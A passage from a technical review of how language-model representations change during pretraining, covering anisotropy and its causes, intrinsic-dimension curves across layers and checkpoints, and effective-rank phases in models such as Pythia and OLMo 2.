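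They tested the explanation with a modified optimiser, Coupled Adam, which gives every token vector the same second moment, the average over the vocabulary. This restores the cancellation. They trained matching models with each optimiser, all with weight tying, and divided the length of the mean token vector by the average length of the token vectors:

| Model and training data | Standard Adam | Coupled Adam |
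|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, 5 billion tokens | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 125 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, 52 billion tokens | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Since the two optimisers differ only in how they treat these second moments, this is good causal evidence that Adam produces most of the offset in the token vectors. For the small models, the ratio under standard Adam also rises with the amount of training data. Each row is a separate run with a complete learning-rate schedule, so the rise isn't due to runs being at different points in their schedules. In the larger models, some offset remained even with Coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause, because their derivation covers only output-side gradients.

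None of this explains the stretching that Razzhigaev and colleagues measured, because a common shift doesn't alter the spectrum of centred vectors. Weight tying can't be necessary for the growth either, since the share grew in both BLOOM, which uses it, and Pythia, which doesn't. Tying may still affect how large the offset becomes. Machina and Mercer (2024), whose work Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk discuss, found large Pythia models more isotropic than comparable models and attributed this to Pythia's separate input and output matrices.

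### Self-attention

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested whether anisotropy requires rare tokens. It measured average cosine similarity in models that read characters or bytes, whose small vocabularies should largely avoid rare tokens. Every one of these models was clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed to be more anisotropic than the rest. In transformers trained on speech, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. All but two of the vision transformers had high values in some layers, while most convolutional vision networks were close to isotropic.

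These comparisons suggest that the transformer architecture contributes to anisotropy, and Godey and colleagues propose that attention is the reason. An attention head converts each token's vector into a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and a softmax turns each query's scores into weights that sum to 1. Attention is sharp when a few tokens receive most of the weight.

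They first fed random token vectors to an untrained transformer block, with weights randomly initialized as in BERT. They added the same vector to every token vector to imitate a drift away from the origin. Attention became sharper as the added vector got longer. At every length, the block's outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than its inputs, so even an untrained block adds a little anisotropy.

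Godey and colleagues also examined checkpoints from MultiBERT, a set of repeated BERT training runs. In nearly every attention head, the average query and the average key gradually came to point in the same direction or in opposite directions. Over the same period, attention grew sharper in all layers. They suggest that training rewards sharp attention and that the drift in queries and keys helps produce it by making their dot products larger.

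Larger dot products between the average query and the average key are not enough to explain the last step, the sharpening of attention. Softmax weights don't change when the same number is added to all of a query's scores, which is all the average key does, so its growth can't sharpen attention. Growth in the average query can, because it magnifies differences between keys, but it favours the same keys for every token. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a correlation and haven't proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

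Models without self-attention can be anisotropic too. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that carries a running memory through the text instead of using attention. The comparison with transformers is loose, because these states are the model's memory and not its residual stream. Within transformers, attention is also not the only source of anisotropy. Cao and colleagues measured R before and after each operation within a block of Qwen3-0.6B, and found that both attention and the MLP increased it at an early checkpoint, while the increase came mainly from the MLP at a late one.

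### Common tokens and the local surface

Bernas and colleagues offer an explanation of stretching that starts from common tokens. They assume that the vectors around some centre μ lie close to a smooth curved surface. Near μ, this surface nearly coincides with its tangent plane, the flat surface that touches it at μ.

If a vector is displaced from μ by a distance t along the tangent plane, the curvature of the surface also moves it off the plane by a distance of order t². On the curve y = x²/2, for example, the height is a twentieth of x at x = 0.1 and a two-hundredth of x at x = 0.01. The closer the vectors stay to μ, the flatter their cloud is. Variance is a squared quantity, so it is of order t² along the plane and t⁴ off it.

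The gradient for a weight matrix is the average, over tokens, of the error signal at the matrix's output multiplied by the vector at its input. The weights that respond to a given direction therefore tend to receive larger updates if the input vectors extend further in that direction. The gradient is of order t along the tangent plane but only of order t² off it. These updates make the model's outputs depend more on the tangent directions, and later gradients may be concentrated even more in those directions. Attention could add to the effect, because the part of each score that comes from tangent directions alone is of order t², while the part that comes from off-plane directions alone is of order t⁴.

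The argument applies best to common tokens if they stay close to their centres. As evidence that they do, Bernas and colleagues measured how far each token's starting vector was from its average position across checkpoints, excluding the beginning of training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, common tokens stayed closer, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In two sizes of EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. But these distances don't measure how widely a token's hidden vectors spread across contexts. A common word appears in very varied contexts, so its hidden vectors might spread widely even if its starting vector hardly moves during training.

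The derivation also has a gap. It sets upper limits of order t on the tangent gradient and order t² on the off-plane gradient, but these don't limit the ratio of the two gradients. If the error signal were unrelated to position along the plane, the tangent gradient could average out to nearly zero, however far the vectors extended.

#### The gradient test

Bernas and colleagues tested the account on seven decoders and three encoders. For each model, they chose 24 tokens, from common to rare, and collected each token's hidden vectors in 24 contexts at checkpoints from the first 30% of training. They approximated the tangent plane with the 4 to 12 leading principal directions of these vectors. They then computed gradients in eight new contexts, at the early checkpoints and at others from the last 30% of training, and used the directions fitted early for both.

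Their main result is an energy ratio, the squared size of the gradient per fitted direction divided by the same quantity for an equal number of directions at right angles to them. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. As a further control, they compared the fitted directions with 20 random sets, also at right angles to them. In the early phase the ratio was often above 10, and the fitted directions frequently beat all 20 random sets, which gives the lowest p-value the test allows, about 0.048. Three models show how much the ratios vary:

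| Model | Type | First block's output, early | First block's output, late | Middle block's input, early | Middle block's input, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | decoder | 1,200 | 565 | 59 | 22 |
| EuroBERT-610m | encoder | 69 | 256 | 21 | 2.3 |
| ModernCamemBERT | encoder | 64 | 102 | 66 | 337 |

Bernas and colleagues describe the effect as weaker late in training and weaker in encoders, especially EuroBERT. This fits the middle of EuroBERT-610m, where the ratio fell to 2.3 and some random sets did as well as the fitted directions in both phases. But the tendency to weaken late has clear exceptions. The ratio at the same model's first block rose, as did both ratios for ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder.

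In a second test, Bernas and colleagues checked whether the fitted directions account for the gradients' own anisotropy. They removed those directions from the gradients and recomputed a version of IsoScore. At the input of SmolLM2-1.7B's first block, this raised the score by 44% in the early phase and by 10% in the late phase. Removing an equal number of other directions lowered it by less than 0.2%. Late results were again mixed, and in the last layer of Pythia-160m, removing the fitted directions made the gradients slightly less isotropic.

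They conclude that anisotropy mostly develops early, when gradients favour these directions most, and then persists because later updates are smaller. That agrees with Razzhigaev and colleagues' curves, which grow and then plateau. However, the "early" checkpoints come from the first 30% of training, which in Pythia is about 43,000 steps, so the test can't show whether the preference appeared before or after the sharp changes near step 1,000.

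The energy ratio is also weak evidence for the role of curvature. The fitted directions are chosen as the ones in which the early vectors vary most. Since the gradient is a product of error signals and input vectors, it will usually be large in any direction where the inputs vary a lot, even if they don't lie near a curved surface. A better test would divide each direction's gradient by the variance of the inputs in that direction and check whether the gradient still favored the fitted directions. The results fit a simpler feedback, in which directions that already have high variance receive most of the learning signal. Neither test establishes that this makes the hidden representations more stretched, because both measure the gradients.

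### Is anisotropy harmful?

Anisotropy most clearly harms methods that compare vectors by their angles. When every pair of vectors has a cosine near 1, the differences that reflect meaning are tiny. As *Lost in State Space* points out, angles between vectors are about ten times smaller at a cosine of 0.9999 than at 0.99. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared cosines between token vectors with people's ratings of word similarity. For the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the correlation was 0.05 with standard Adam and 0.57 with Coupled Adam. For the 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, it was 0.54 with standard Adam and 0.67 with Coupled Adam.

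Subtracting the mean after training can fix much of this problem, because it removes the offset. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) subtracts the mean before comparing token vectors in six large models. Of these, GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

Centring doesn't help methods that discard directions with little variance. Holmström and colleagues examined one such method, which measures how far a model shares its representations across languages. It first keeps only enough principal components to cover 98% of the variance, which leaves two in the models whose variance is most concentrated. A simple classifier using those two components identified a text's language no better than chance, but one using the discarded directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. The method gave these models high sharing scores because it had discarded the information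 that separates the languages.

These problems affect people who measure or reuse the vectors, but may not affect the model itself. A shift common to all output vectors adds the same amount to every token's score, so it leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Coupled Adam removed most of the shift, with mixed effects on the loss. It lowered the loss from 3.03 to 2.97 in a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. In a 2.6-billion-parameter model, it raised the loss from 2.257 to 2.273 with 52 billion training tokens and lowered it from 2.131 to 2.129 with 210 billion, but each of these comparisons used only one run per optimiser.

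The offset does cause problems when developers train with very low numerical precision. Four-bit formats store numbers in blocks that share a scale, so a few large values in a block make the rounding coarser for the small ones. Cao and colleagues found that by late in training the mean vector accounted for most of the largest values in deep layers. When they stored the mean separately, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's loss was 1.19% higher than with 16-bit training, compared with 2.05% higher for an NVIDIA method that smooths out large values.

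Anisotropy may even be useful. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue that isotropy is incompatible with the well-separated clusters that a classifier needs. Suppose a cloud of representations has a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, so each direction has 1% of the total. If half the points then move five units one way along the first direction and the other half move five units the opposite way, a classifier can easily separate the two groups. The variance in that direction rises to 26, or 21% of the new total. The conflict between isotropy and separation would be milder with many classes spread evenly in all directions.

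In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff added a term to the training objective that pushes isotropy up or down while a pretrained model is fine-tuned on a particular task. Reducing isotropy often improved performance. This is direct evidence that more isotropy isn't always better in fine-tuning, but the best shape during pretraining could be different. *Meaning at the Planck scale* (2024), reviewing work on BERT and similar models, describes the effects of reducing anisotropy as mixed. It suggests this may be because vectors can be spread evenly within individual clusters even when the whole cloud is not.

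Holmström and colleagues' comparison of 21 models also counts against the idea that anisotropy is generally harmful. They fine-tuned each model on English tasks and tested it in other languages. The Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families did best and were also the most anisotropic, with average cosines of 0.99 and two components covering 98% of the variance. OPT-6.7B had the same average cosine, but its variance was far less concentrated, and it did much worse. However, the difference in performance could be due to training data alone, since Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and OPT on 180 billion tokens of mostly English text.

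## Does intrinsic dimension rise and then fall?

The anisotropy of decoders' representations grows and then levels off during pretraining, but findings differ on how their intrinsic dimension changes. Researchers using nearest-neighbour estimators have reported a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, a steady rise, and a steady fall, sometimes within one model family. They started measuring at different checkpoints and used different layers and texts, so some of these results may not actually conflict.

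### A rise and then a fall

Razzhigaev and colleagues make the broadest claim. They used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of Wikipedia token vectors at every layer of six decoders, at successive training checkpoints, and averaged the estimates over the layers. The decoders were BLOOM at four sizes from 560 million to 7 billion parameters, Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama-1.1B. The average dimension rose sharply early in training and later declined, while the models' performance kept improving. The team also tried two other nearest-neighbour estimators on some of the models and got similar results.

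They suggest that a model first unfolds information into a higher-dimensional space and then compresses it into more compact concepts. They plot the curves but don't state the step or height of any peak. TinyLlama-1.1B had a higher dimension than BLOOM-1.1B both at its peak and at the end of training, so parameter count alone doesn't determine the height of the curve.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also report that the rise and fall don't correlate with the length of the learning-rate warm-up. This is a weak test because it compares only three warm-up lengths (375 million tokens for all four BLOOM models, 3 billion for Pythia and 4 billion for TinyLlama), and the three model families also differ in architecture, data and vocabulary.

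Warm-up ends too early to be the direct cause of the late fall. It takes up 1% of training in Pythia and about 0.1% in the other models. The slow decline of the learning rate after warm-up remains a possible cause.

### A fall before the rise

Lee and colleagues looked more closely at early training, tracking the TwoNN dimension at each layer of Pythia-410M, 1.4B and 6.9B. They used the last tokens of 17-word sentences from their artificial grammar. In all three models the dimension fell sharply before about step 1,000. It then redistributed across the layers, and some layers ended much higher than others. Passages from the Pile gave a similar dip slightly before step 1,000, so the drop isn't specific to the grammar.

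Early in training, shuffled sentences with 12 free word choices had a clearly higher dimension than those with three. Around step 1,000 this gap shrank to almost nothing, while the gap for normal sentences settled at about 25. By the end, dimension varied widely across layers on normal text but little on shuffled text. Lee and colleagues conclude that an untrained network passes on the surface variety of its input, whereas a trained one responds to structure that shuffling destroys. On this reading, the early fall in dimension reflects the loss of variation that the network had merely inherited from the words.

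BERT shows a similar early fall. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT-base from three random seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps. They applied TwoNN to the vector of the special token that BERT places at the start of every text. The dimension declined for most of training, especially steeply just before a sudden drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. It rose briefly during that drop, then resumed its decline. An estimate of Fisher information, based on the squared size of the loss gradient, also rose and then slowly fell.

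The learning-rate warm-up can't directly explain this rise, because it ended at step 10,000 and the rate then declined linearly. BERT and Pythia reach their turning points after similar numbers of tokens. Each BERT step processes about 131,000 tokens, so steps 20,000 to 30,000 correspond to 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens, compared with 2.1 billion at Pythia's step 1,000. The similarity may be a coincidence, since BERT learns to predict only 15% of its tokens and Pythia nearly all of them.

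The heights of the two curves are not comparable because Chen and colleagues based their distances on cosines. If they used one minus the cosine, each distance is half the squared straight-line distance between the vectors after scaling them to length 1. Squaring the distances doubles ln μ, where μ is the ratio of the two neighbour distances. This halves the TwoNN estimate but doesn't change the shape of the curve.

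### The peak in the middle layers

Intrinsic dimension also varies with depth within a single checkpoint. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured it in five fully trained decoders (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 hidden dimensions. The measurements used the last token of each 20-token passage, drawn from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile.

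In each model, the dimension rises to a peak and then declines. The peak begins around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, smaller peak appears near the output, and in OLMo it is as high as the first. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. Each model's highest TwoNN estimate was between about 19 and 22.

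Cheng and colleagues found no peak in untrained models, so architecture alone cannot explain the peak. In trained models, the dimension stayed low at every layer when the text was shuffled, which means the peak also depends on coherent input.

To find out what happens at the peak, Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors. Through the peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering a sentence's length but reached or came close to their best accuracy at spotting swapped words, reversed clauses and words that didn't fit. The researchers infer that the peak is where a model first completes an analysis of a sentence's grammar and meaning.

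In models that predicted text better, the peak in intrinsic dimension tended to start at an earlier layer. Across 15 combinations of model and text source, the rank correlation between average prediction error and the peak's starting layer was 0.65. The correlation between prediction error and the peak's height was weaker, at −0.46, and not statistically significant. The 15 combinations include only five models, so neither correlation is strong evidence.

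In decoders, the top-eigenvalue share and intrinsic dimension both peak in the middle layers. The two peaks can coexist because one direction can carry most of the variance while close neighbours still differ in many other directions.

#### How the peak develops

Cheng and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through five checkpoints, at steps 512, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000. Intrinsic dimension rose in every layer, and its profile over depth became more sharply peaked. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) reports the same general growth at nine checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) also describes intrinsic dimension as growing over pretraining. None of the three papers reports a late fall.

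All three used Gride, the less noise-sensitive alternative to TwoNN. Cheng and colleagues mostly compared the 32nd neighbour with the 64th, choosing a range where the estimate was stable. At step 512, however, they compared the fourth with the eighth on two of the three text sources. Noise usually raises estimates based on closer neighbours, so this choice more likely hid part of the rise than created it. For the novels, they used the same neighbours at every checkpoint.

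Cheng and Antonello found that the peak in intrinsic dimension moved between layers during training and settled at layer 13. A moving peak can make one layer's dimension rise and fall even if the overall profile keeps its shape. Suppose the peak has a constant height of 30 and moves from layer 18 to layer 13. The dimension at layer 16 rises as the peak arrives and falls after it passes, though the average over all layers may not change. Interpreting a single layer's curve therefore requires comparing it with the curves of neighbouring layers.

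### Why an average over layers can mislead

Bernas and colleagues report separate intrinsic-dimension estimates for the first, middle and last layers of three models. They recorded MLP activations on Wikipedia text, approximated them as mixtures of a limited set of learned directions, and estimated the dimension in the space of those directions. The table gives their TwoNN estimates for three stretches of each training run, with a simple mean of the three layers added.

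| Model and steps | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, 10,000–22,000 | 52 | 76 | 16 | 48 |
| Pythia-410M, 94,000–106,000 | 47 | 63 | 12 | 41 |
| Pythia-410M, 126,000–138,000 | 45 | 68 | 12 | 42 |
| SmolLM2-360M, 160,000–640,000 | 47 | 73 | 30 | 50 |
| SmolLM2-360M, 1.44–1.92 million | 45 | 77 | 19 | 47 |
| SmolLM2-360M, 2.08–2.56 million | 44 | 64 | 15 | 41 |
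| EuroBERT-210M, 10,000–60,000 | 55 | 52 | 61 | 56 |
| EuroBERT-210M, 130,000–180,000 | 70 | 24 | 53 | 49 |
| EuroBERT-210M, 430,000–480,000 | 68 | 34 | 45 | 49 |

EuroBERT is the clearest case of a mean hiding differences between layers. Between the first and second stretches, the first layer gains about 16 dimensions while the middle layer loses 28. Between the second and third, the mean stays at 49, but the middle layer gains about 10 dimensions and the last layer loses about 7. The mean alone shows a moderate decline followed by a plateau, a pattern that none of the three layers follows.

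An average also gives most weight to layers with high dimensions. In SmolLM2, the last layer's dimension halves over the run. Between the first two stretches it falls by about 11, but the mean falls by only 3, partly because the middle layer's dimension rises.

The two decoders have a lower mean at the end than at the start, which agrees with the late decline that Razzhigaev and colleagues reported. But small changes in the table deserve little weight. The estimate for Pythia's first layer rose from 45 to 54 and fell back to 47 in consecutive stretches in the middle of the run. The late recovery in Pythia's middle layer, from 63 to 68, is smaller than either of those changes.

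Bernas and colleagues also used a graph-based estimator, which infers the dimension from how the total length of the links between neighbouring points grows as more points are added. Its estimates are lower than TwoNN's throughout. In Pythia's middle layer, the estimate fell from 37 to 22 and ended at 24, much like TwoNN's. In SmolLM2's middle layer, it rose from 19 to 27 and then dropped to 23, whereas TwoNN's ended well below where it started. In EuroBERT's last layer, it began and ended at 22, while TwoNN's fell from 61 to 45. Whether a layer appears to expand or contract can therefore depend on the estimator, even for the same activations.

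Effective rank seems to change more uniformly across layers than intrinsic dimension does. Li and colleagues found that it goes through the same sequence of phases throughout the network, and used this to justify measuring only the last layer. The last layer would be a poor substitute for the others when measuring intrinsic dimension.

### Can one curve fit all the results?

A single curve with an early fall, a rise and a slow final fall could reconcile these findings, if each study saw a different part of it. The curve would also need to fit a result from outside language. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, trained a small vision transformer to classify ImageNet-100 images into 100 categories and applied TwoNN to 1,000 validation images. In nearly all layers, the dimension rose rapidly and then levelled off without falling. By the end of training it was highest at layer 8 of 12, so in this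 model too the dimension peaked at an intermediate layer.

| Study | Model | Estimator | Text or images | Layers | First checkpoint | Shape found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | BLOOM (four sizes), Pythia-2.8B, TinyLlama-1.1B | TwoNN | Wikipedia tokens | mean of all | not stated | sharp rise, later fall |
| Lee and colleagues | Pythia-410M, 1.4B, 6.9B | TwoNN | last tokens of 17-word sentences | each | start of training | sharp fall before step 1,000, then redistribution |
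| Chen and colleagues | BERT-base | TwoNN, cosine distance | first token of each text | not stated | not stated | fall, brief rise, long fall |
| Cheng and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | Gride | last tokens of 20-token passages | each | step 512 | rise in every layer |
| Cheng and Antonello | Pythia-6.9B | Gride | last tokens of 20-word Pile passages | each | step 1,000 | general rise, with a moving peak |
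| Bernas and colleagues | Pythia-410M | TwoNN, graph-based | Wikipedia, MLP activations | first, middle, last | step 10,000 | mostly falling |
| Bernas and colleagues | SmolLM2-360M | TwoNN, graph-based | Wikipedia, MLP activations | first, middle, last | step 160,000 | last layer halves, middle depends on estimator |
| Bernas and colleagues | EuroBERT-210M | TwoNN, graph-based | Wikipedia, MLP activations | first, middle, last | step 10,000 | layers move in opposite directions |
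| Kapil and Upla | ViT-Small/16 (vision) | TwoNN | 1,000 ImageNet-100 images | each | not stated | rise to a plateau |

The early fall fits most of the evidence well. Lee and colleagues found it in three sizes of Pythia and on two kinds of text, and BERT's steep decline comes at a similar number of tokens. Most of the other language-model studies started measuring too late in training to detect it. Even the Pythia-6.9B curve that starts at step 512 may begin near the bottom of the dip. Razzhigaev and colleagues' curve for Pythia-2.8B could be an exception. It would fit if it began at step 1,000 or later, which must be the case if they used Pythia's first release and left out the untrained model. If it included several checkpoints from the first 1,000 steps and still opened with a rise, it would contradict Lee and colleagues' result.

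Intrinsic dimension rises in both decoders and BERT, but the length of the rise varies greatly. In BERT it lasts at most about 10,000 steps, or 1.3 billion tokens, and interrupts a general decline. In Pythia-6.9B it continues from roughly 1 billion tokens to 300 billion. The two curves may have the same sequence of turns, but they probably don't reflect the same process at the same pace.

The vision transformer is weak evidence either way. It was trained on labelled images over 100 passes through the same data, whereas most language models are trained on most of their text only once. If Kapil and Upla took their first measurement after a full pass, they could have missed an initial fall. Still, intrinsic dimension didn't fall late in training, which suggests that training a transformer doesn't always end in contraction.

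#### The late fall

The results fit a single curve least well late in training, and the clearest conflict is among the Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, TwoNN estimates for the middle and last layers are lower at the end of training than around steps 10,000 to 22,000. The average for the 2.8-billion-parameter model also declines. But in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the dimension is higher in every layer at step 143,000 than at step 64,000, although a brief peak and partial decline between those checkpoints could have been missed.

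Results for BLOOM-7B make it less likely that larger models peak later and that Pythia-6.9B stopped training before its peak. BLOOM-7B has the same width as Pythia-6.9B and trained on a similar number of tokens (341 billion against 300 billion), yet Razzhigaev and colleagues report a decline for it. Lee and colleagues also measured Pythia-410M and 6.9B by the same method and describe the same pattern in both.

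The declining learning rate doesn't account for the whole fall either. SmolLM2's learning rate was mostly constant, yet the intrinsic dimension of its last layer still dropped from 30 to 19 in the first three-quarters of the steps covered. The middle layer's dimension dropped from 77 to 64 only in the final stretch, when the learning rate also fell, so the declining rate may have contributed there.

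Intrinsic dimension can fall or rise during fine-tuning, so these results don't show that contraction is a general sign of learning. *Less is More* (2025) found that the average local dimension fell in all layers on the fine-tuning data. In separate experiments on grokking, where a model begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, the fall coincided with the rise in validation accuracy. But *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the dimension sometimes fell at first and then generally rose as fine-tuning continued.

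*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that the intrinsic dimension of the encoder RoBERTa fell steadily throughout pretraining. In that paper, the term means an estimate of how many directions of change in a model's weights are enough to learn a task, not a measure of the shape of its representations.

Differences in method may explain the conflicting Pythia results. The studies that found a late fall used TwoNN, while those that found continued growth in the 6.9-billion-parameter model used Gride at a larger scale. If noise in the vectors shrank while the broader surface gained dimensions, the TwoNN estimate could fall while the Gride estimate rose for the same vectors.

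The choice of vectors could have a similar effect. Razzhigaev and colleagues used running text, where vectors from the same passage could become more alike during training. This could lower the estimated dimension even if the model's separation of different passages did not change. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by taking one token from each short passage. Bernas and colleagues measured MLP activations, which can contract while the residual stream expands.

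Applying Gride at several scales to both kinds of token sample, at the same Pythia checkpoints and layers, would separate the effect of the estimator from that of the text. Repeating the measurements on MLP activations would show whether the late fall also depends on where in the network the vectors come from.

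## Does effective rank pass through the same stages?

In the curve that best fits the results, intrinsic dimension falls, rises and then slowly falls again. Li and colleagues report the same sequence for effective rank, using one method on two model families. This similarity doesn't show that the two quantities change direction at the same time, because they measure different properties of the representations.

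### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of English web text, through successive checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2. From each sequence they kept the last token's vector at the last layer, which the model converts directly into its prediction of the next token. They centred these vectors and computed the effective rank and the spectral decay exponent from the eigenvalues. The main analysis covers Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion.

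In both families, effective rank fell quickly at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, then declined. The decay exponent moved in the opposite direction in each phase. Li and colleagues call the three phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking", and associate the second with memorising short phrases and the third with better question answering. Their "warmup" refers to a change in the representations, not to learning-rate warm-up, although the two happen at about the same time.

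That overlap gives the best available date for the first turn, because the paper plots the curves without listing the steps at which they bend. If the collapse ends when the learning rate reaches its peak, the first turn comes at these points:

| Model | End of learning-rate warm-up | Tokens seen by then | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | step 1,430 | 3.0 billion | 300 billion |
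| OLMo 2 1B | step 2,000 | 4.2 billion | about 4 trillion |
| OLMo 2 7B | step 2,000 | 8.4 billion | about 4 trillion |

Pythia's checkpoints nearest the learning rate's peak are at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so we can't tell from them whether effective rank turns just before that peak or just after. The second turn, from expansion to compression, is harder to date. Li and colleagues report correlations between effective rank and accuracy on science questions, and the p-values imply that they used 20 of the 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model. If they used the same 20 to plot the effective-rank curves, the step at which effective rank peaks could be uncertain by several thousand steps.

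Li and colleagues interpret the repetitive text that OLMo 2 7B produces at step 1,000 as a symptom of the collapse. One continuation describes the sky as "dark" and then repeats the word to the end, and the others loop in similar ways. At step 920,000 the continuations are mostly coherent, although one about a ship keeps returning to the same pirate captain. The early repetition is weak evidence about the geometry of the representations, because a model at that stage of training would probably repeat itself whatever its effective rank.

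The pattern held up well under changes in method. It persisted in OLMo 2 1B with different numbers and lengths of sequences, and on other datasets, both in that model and in the Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Intermediate layers went through the same phases as the last layer, and so did Pythia models with as few as 160 million parameters. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on a particular sample of text. But each model comes from a single training run, so it's unclear how much the turns would move with a different random seed.

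The three phases also appear in both OLMo 2, which normalises the outputs of its blocks, and Pythia, which normalises the inputs to its blocks, so neither arrangement is necessary for them.

Li and colleagues describe compression as keeping variance along the dominant directions while the other directions contract. Their measures support the claim about the dominant directions better than the claim that the others contract. Effective rank and the decay exponent depend only on relative variances, so both can indicate compression even when variance grows in every direction. For example, if two eigenvalues grow from 4 and 1 to 16 and 2, the effective rank falls from 1.65 to 1.42. To show that the weaker directions contract, a study would have to report the eigenvalues themselves.

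### More turns in a longer run

In OLMo 2 7B, effective rank goes through more than three phases, expanding and contracting a second time late in the run. Li and colleagues mention this briefly and suggest that further pretraining may bring additional phases. Their checks on sample count, sequence length and dataset used Pythia and OLMo 2 1B, so they don't test whether the second expansion and contraction in the 7B model are equally robust.

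The extra turns matter because Pythia's whole run is less than a tenth as long as OLMo 2's. Pythia's apparent final compression may just be the phase it was in when training stopped. OLMo 2's learning rate declines smoothly after warm-up, so no obvious event in the schedule explains a second expansion. A change in the training data might explain it, but there is no second run for comparison.

The results for OLMo 2 1B are also hard to fit to this sequence. Li and colleagues fine-tuned its checkpoints on conversations and noted that longer pretraining went with a higher effective rank. But across about 75 checkpoints of the same model, effective rank correlated at −0.62 with accuracy on science questions, which suggests that it was generally lower at the more capable checkpoints. Both results could be true if the fine-tuned checkpoints came from a stretch of pretraining in which effective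 rank was rising again.

Effective rank can also keep changing after compression. In a Llama model, it rose and fell again during training after pretraining. The sequence of collapse, expansion and compression therefore describes the first few hundred billion tokens well in these models, but it doesn't yet describe pretraining as a whole.

### The pattern in other models

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) report the closest replication in *Logic Before Language*. They trained Qwen3-based models with 14 layers and 254 million parameters on about 109 billion tokens of educational web text. They followed Li and colleagues' method, using the last token of each of 15,000 held-out passages, and averaged the results within three groups of layers. Effective rank rose early in training and later fell, while the decay exponent fell and then rose.

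They don't report an initial collapse. Their checkpoints are 2,000 steps (about 0.4 billion tokens) apart, so a very short collapse could have ended before the first checkpoint. They still find the expansion and compression, which is useful confirmation because the architecture, data and research group are all different.

The study also shows how much effective rank can vary between models that perform equally well. Before training on ordinary text, three models were trained on nested brackets, simple algorithms such as sorting, and formal logical derivations, respectively. A fourth started from random weights. The logic-trained model developed a distinctively low effective rank, and the difference persisted throughout the run. Yet its final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 11.07, the same as the bracket-trained model's. Effective rank therefore depends on a model's starting weights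 as well as its progress through training, so a single value can't show which phase the model has reached.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) measured a related property and found no such phases. Effective depth compares the clouds of vectors at different layers of one checkpoint. It equals 1 if the clouds are all the same apart from rotation and scale, and equals the number of layers, L, if they are completely dissimilar. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, even unrelated additions of equal size would give 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2.

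In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, effective depth rose steadily from about 1.08 at 2 billion tokens to 1.42 at 300 billion. In OLMo 2 7B, it stayed 40% to 41% below the reference value from 412 billion tokens to 3.5 trillion. Neither curve rises and falls as effective rank does. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who found the phases at all depths, because the similarity between layers need not change if every layer's representations expand along the same directions at the same time.

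### Effective ranks near 2

Bernas and colleagues report effective ranks that seem hard to reconcile with a two- to threefold expansion. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, the effective rank they measure falls from 4.4 to about 2 and stays there. In the middle layer, it falls from 261 to 204 without any rise. The table shows some of their results for three models.

| Model and steps | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
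|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, 10,000–22,000 | 142 | 261 | 4.4 |
| Pythia-410M, 42,000–54,000 | 134 | 234 | 1.8 |
| Pythia-410M, 126,000–138,000 | 128 | 204 | 2.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M, 160,000–640,000 | 119 | 235 | 30.5 |
| SmolLM2-360M, 800,000–1.28 million | 106 | 243 | 2.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M, 2.08–2.56 million | 88 | 214 | 1.9 |
| EuroBERT-210M, 10,000–60,000 | 167 | 164 | 211 |
| EuroBERT-210M, 130,000–180,000 | 202 | 3.0 | 165 |
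| EuroBERT-210M, 430,000–480,000 | 197 | 7.2 | 119 |

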